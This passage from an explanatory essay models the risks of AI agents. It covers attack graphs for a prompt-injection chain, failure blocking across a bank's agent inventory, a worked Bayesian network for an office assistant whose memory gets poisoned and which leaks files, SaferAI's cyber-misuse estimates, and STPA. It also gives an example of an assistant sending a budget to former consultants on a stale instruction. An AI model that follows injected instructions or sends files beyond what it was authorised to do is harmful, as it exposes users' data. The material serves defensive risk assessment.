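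Multiplying probabilities also gives the wrong result when two preconditions depend on the same earlier event. The graph represents this dependence correctly, but the scoring method ignores it. In the email application, the rule for leaked data requires a prompt injection, a sorting error and leaked instructions, and the last two already depend on the injection. If the injection works half the time and every other step always follows, the data would leak half the time. But under the rules as Gandhi and colleagues list them, the calculation includes the injection four times and gives 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent.

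ATAG scores individual agents separately by multiplying an attack success rate by the agent's number of connections. The number of connections roughly indicates how far a compromise could spread, but it is a poor measure of harm because an agent with only one connection could have access to the payroll. Gandhi and colleagues publish graphs for both applications but no path scores, so their case studies don't show whether the ranking works.

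### Failures that spread through an inventory

An attack graph can also have whole agents as its nodes. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose such a graph for banks, which already keep inventories of their financial models. An arrow from one agent to another means that the second agent uses the first agent's output or calls the first agent as a tool.

Each agent starts with a score based on its potential impact, its autonomy and its tools. When an agent fails a behavioural test, the system blocks every agent downstream of it, however distant. It also adds 15 points to a downstream agent's score for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one. These penalties show how deeply an agent is involved in the failure but don't determine whether the system blocks it.

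Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated an inventory of 17 invented agents with 15 connections and made the trade-execution agent fail. The system blocked the six agents downstream of it and left the other ten running. They prove that the system will always block exactly the agents downstream of a failure. This follows directly from the blocking rule, so the proof establishes which agents the system will stop, but not which ones the failure has actually affected.

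The rule treats every connection as certain to pass on a failure. If each connection actually passed on an error 20 per cent of the time, an agent two steps away by a single route would be affected only 4 per cent of the time, but the system would block it every time. A bank might accept so many unnecessary blocks for an agent that executes trades, but probably not for one that formats reports.

The penalties can also make agents' scores hard to compare. After the failure, the score of the agent that formats reports rises from 4.8 to 29.8 points, slightly above the 29.0 of a working agent that reports the bank's capital. Ranking the two together makes little sense, because most of the first score comes from upstream problems, while the second reflects how much damage the agent could do.

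The graph can miss weaknesses that agents share. If the trading agent failed because of a flaw in its language model, a credit agent on the same model might have the flaw too, but in the graph it would keep running unless it used the trading agent's output. The bank could fix this by giving the shared model its own node, upstream of both agents.

The simulation also tested a monitor designed to detect changes in agents' written reasoning. It flagged only the failed agent and the six blocked ones. However, the "reasoning" consisted of artificially generated vectors, and Narayanan and Nagaraj had deliberately shifted the vectors of those seven agents. The simulation used no language model, so the framework has not yet been tested on a real failure.

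### A Bayesian network for the office assistant

A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node is an uncertain event or quantity, with probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. It cannot contain loops, so the office assistant's network needs separate nodes for a leak in the session that reads the malicious email and a leak in a later session. The table gives invented probabilities for one month's email.

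| Event | Depends on | Probability if that has happened |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant follows an injected instruction | Nothing else in the network | 0.10 |
| Its memory becomes poisoned | A followed injection | 0.5 |
| A file leaks in the same session | A followed injection | 0.2 |
| A file leaks in a later session | Poisoned memory | 0.3 |

Each of the last three events is impossible if the event it depends on has not happened. The chances of the two leaks are

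P(same-session leak) = 0.10 × 0.2 = 2.0 per cent

P(later leak) = 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.5 per cent.

They add up to 3.5 per cent, which counts the cases with both leaks twice. Once the assistant has followed an injection, the chance of avoiding a same-session leak is 0.8 and the chance of avoiding a later one is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.85. Therefore

P(any leak) = 0.10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.85) = 3.2 per cent

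P(both leaks) = 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.3 per cent.

If the leaks were independent, the chance of both would be 0.02 × 0.015, or 0.03 per cent. The true chance is ten times as high because both leaks need the same one-in-ten event. An assessor who assumed independence would still estimate the chance of at least one leak almost correctly, at 3.47 per cent.

The 3.5 per cent sum is still the right figure for estimating losses if each leak causes separate damage, while 3.2 per cent is the chance of at least one leak.

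The network can also update the estimates after an incident. A same-session leak shows that the assistant followed an injection, so the chance of a later leak rises from 1.5 to 15 per cent. The company should therefore check the assistant's memory, even after deleting the email. Without a same-session leak, the chance of a later one falls slightly, to about 1.2 per cent.

These results assume that, once the assistant has followed an injection, a leak in the same session does not change the chance of a later one. A shared safeguard could make that false. Suppose the company's filter on outgoing mail has a 50 per cent chance of working, and is either working in both sessions or broken in both. A working filter stops every leak. If the filter is broken, the chance of a leak is 0.4 in the same session and 0.6 from poisoned memory in the later one. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.3, but the chance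 of both leaks doubles to 0.6 per cent and the chance of any leak falls to 2.9 per cent. The analyst would represent this by adding a node for the filter, with arrows to both leaks.

### Choosing between defences

The company might remove the assistant's memory or train the model to follow half as many injections.

| Change | Any leak | Both leaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 0.30% |
| Remove memory | 2.0% | 0% |
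| Halve followed injections | 1.6% | 0.15% |
| Both changes | 1.0% | 0% |

Halving the injections prevents more leaks than removing memory because it reduces both earlier and later leaks, while removing memory affects only the later ones. Removing memory might have seemed more effective because memory poisoning follows half of all successful injections.

The ranking is particularly sensitive to how often poisoned memory leads to a leak. If this happened more than 50 per cent of the time, instead of 30, removing memory would be the better choice. The company therefore only needs enough evidence to tell whether the true figure is above or below 50 per cent. If it is 30 per cent, about 50 independent tests of an assistant with poisoned memory would probably be enough to show that it is below 50.

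Severity can also reverse the ranking of the two defenses. Suppose a same-session leak costs $10,000 and a leak in a later session costs $100,000, because the attacker has had time to learn which files are valuable. The expected loss is then $1,700 a month. Halving the injections cuts it to $850, while removing memory cuts it to $200.

### From benchmark scores to expected damage

In December 2025, the organisation SaferAI published the most detailed attempt at this kind of modelling for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The papers cover people who misuse AI to attack others, so they estimate how much AI helps attackers, not how vulnerable an agent is to attack.

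The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. For each one, the expected damage in a year is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The steps come from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Experts estimate the chance of completing each step, assuming the attacker has completed the one before.

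The researchers first used case studies, crime statistics and expert review to estimate a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help. To estimate how each number would change as AI improved, they used two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. An expert might be asked how likely a criminal group would be to complete a step if its AI system could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. The answers link benchmark scores, which are easy to measure, to probabilities that nobody can measure directly.

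The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required each of them to estimate ten numbers at each of five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

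The researchers combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. In each round, a computer picks a value for every number from the ranges given by a single expert, then calculates the damage. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible results. Each round uses a single expert because someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others, and averaging each number across the experts first would lose that covariance.

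### What the estimates showed

Murray and colleagues found that the best AI systems of autumn 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and that it would rise further if AI could solve every task in both benchmarks. The 2025 systems increased expected damage most for amateur phishing. In some scenarios, AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it mainly increased the chance of success or the damage.

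The decreases in espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies probably reflect the estimation method more than the effects of AI. In its explanations, Claude suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. It also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average even when the typical case gets worse. For example, if an attack usually costs $10,000 but costs $1 million one time in ten, the average is $109,000. If an estimator doubled the usual cost to $20,000 but forgot the rare large loss, the expected damage would appear to fall by more than 80 per cent.

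For the scenario that both human experts and Claude estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compound when the numbers are multiplied, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's. Because the other eight scenarios rely on Claude's estimates, their results may be much too low. Claude also sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI system, which is hard to justify when the more capable system can do everything the other can.

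The human estimates had problems too. Experts far from the group's average should usually give wider ranges, but some barely widened theirs. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. The experts disagreed most about quantities, and this disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

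Some evidence suggests that expert review can catch errors. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending the full set to one reviewer, who disputed all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person and covers only deliberate errors, which may be more obvious than honest ones.

### What carries over to agents

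The SaferAI figures don't apply to the office assistant. A model that scores higher on Cybench may be more useful to a criminal, but the score doesn't measure how likely the model is to follow instructions in a stranger's email. A company would need different indicators, such as how often its assistant follows hidden instructions in AgentDojo, and it would have to measure each step on what the previous step produced.

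The structure carries over more easily. The company could separately estimate how many malicious emails it receives, how likely one is to succeed, and how much damage it would do. The method also uses standard gates to connect steps. An AND gate requires every step to succeed, and an OR gate requires at least one. A CHOICE gate is for an attacker who can take only one of several routes, perhaps because trying one would expose the others. The three entry points from the theory section would need an OR gate, and the lethal trifecta would need an AND gate.

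The treatment of dependence needs the most adaptation. Published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook it, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which also comes mainly from SaferAI. The cyber models address it only partly. They condition each step on the one before, but each model has a single attack path, and none links the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. A model of the office assistant needs at least two attack paths that share a cause.

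Murray and colleagues chose Bayesian networks over attack graphs because large attack graphs become unwieldy and often rely on strong independence assumptions. An assessment could still use both, with ATAG-style rules listing the possible paths and a Bayesian network calculating their combined probability without counting shared steps twice.

### Hazard analysis without probabilities

Some methods look for dangerous interactions without estimating how likely they are. Touzet and colleagues recommend adapting one of these, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to AI. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed it for complex systems such as aircraft. It assumes that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because the instructions passing between components can be wrong for the situation.

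An analyst using STPA first lists the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who controls what. The employee controls the assistant through requests and approvals, the assistant controls the mail tool, and each receives feedback from what it controls. For each instruction in the diagram, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long.

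Sending a file is dangerous if the recipient should not have it. Failing to ask for approval is also dangerous, and asking is useless after the file has been sent. By asking whether an instruction stayed in force too long, the analyst finds the accident in which the assistant followed a colleague's old instruction and sent the budget to the company's former consultants. The analyst then looks for the cause, which is that the assistant is not notified when its notes are out of date. An attack graph would probably have missed this accident because no attacker is involved.

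STPA doesn't show which problem to fix first, and its results depend on how well the analysts know the system. But it could identify conditions that neither an attack graph nor a list of known attacks would suggest, and these could be included in a Bayesian network.

### Guessed numbers and missing paths

Many of these probabilities are guesses, and a network that combines four of them into "3.2 per cent" can make the result look more scientific than it is. Ranges help, but they are guesses as well. Calling a risk "medium" doesn't avoid the problem, because the person who chose the word also had some likelihood in mind and left it unstated. A rough number can still be enough for a decision if the analyst checks how wrong it would have to be to change the answer, as in the choice between removing memory and reducing injections.

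Missing paths are a more serious problem, because checking the existing numbers will not reveal them. Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term, the chance that the harm happens in some way the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they have not included every path.

Leaving out a path makes the total too low and can make a defence look better than it is. In the office assistant's network, removing memory cuts the chance of any leak from 3.2 to 2.0 per cent, a reduction of 38 per cent. If there is also an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak by an unknown route, the same change cuts the total from about 4.2 to 3.0 per cent, a reduction of 29 per cent. The 1 per cent is another guess, but leaving out the unknown route assumes its chance is zero, which is almost certainly less accurate.

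The attack on Hugging Face shows how much one path missing from an attack graph can distort a risk estimate. A graph of OpenAI's test that left out the package store's internet connection would have had no path to another company's servers, so the calculated probability of reaching them would have been zero even if every probability in the graph were correct.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed probability may become inaccurate once the company acts on it. If the company removes the assistant's memory, attackers no longer have a second chance and may put more effort into stealing a file immediately. If this raised the chance of a same-session leak from 0.2 to 0.32, the chance of any leak would return to 3.2 per cent, and the company would have gained only protection from a second leak.

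The SaferAI cyber models include attackers' use of AI in detail but leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response. Murray and colleagues justify this omission by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, but the models would overstate the damage if defenders kept up. The models also can't cover attacks that nobody has imagined yet.

Analysts can allow for adaptation by calculating the risk twice, once for an attacker who doesn't adapt and once for one who always takes the best remaining route. For the office assistant without memory, this gives a range of 2.0 to 3.2 per cent. If a defence is worthwhile at both ends of the range, the company doesn't have to predict how attackers will respond.

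### Testing the assumptions

The best reply to these objections is that explicit models are falsifiable. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses stay level, the model needs review. A prediction that losses will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. They concede that real crime data is a difficult test, because AI and crime both change quickly and it is hard to tell which change in one caused which change in the other. They therefore also hope to publish predictions before controlled studies.

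A company could test the office assistant's network much sooner. It could run the assistant in a test environment until it had 200 independent runs in which the assistant followed an injection, and let each continue into later sessions. If the invented probabilities were right, about 40 runs would have a same-session leak, 30 would have a later one and six would have both. If the testers found the expected number of each leak but 12 runs with both, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The individual probabilities would fit the results, but the leaks would probably not be independent after an injection, and the testers should look for something they share, such as the filter on outgoing mail.
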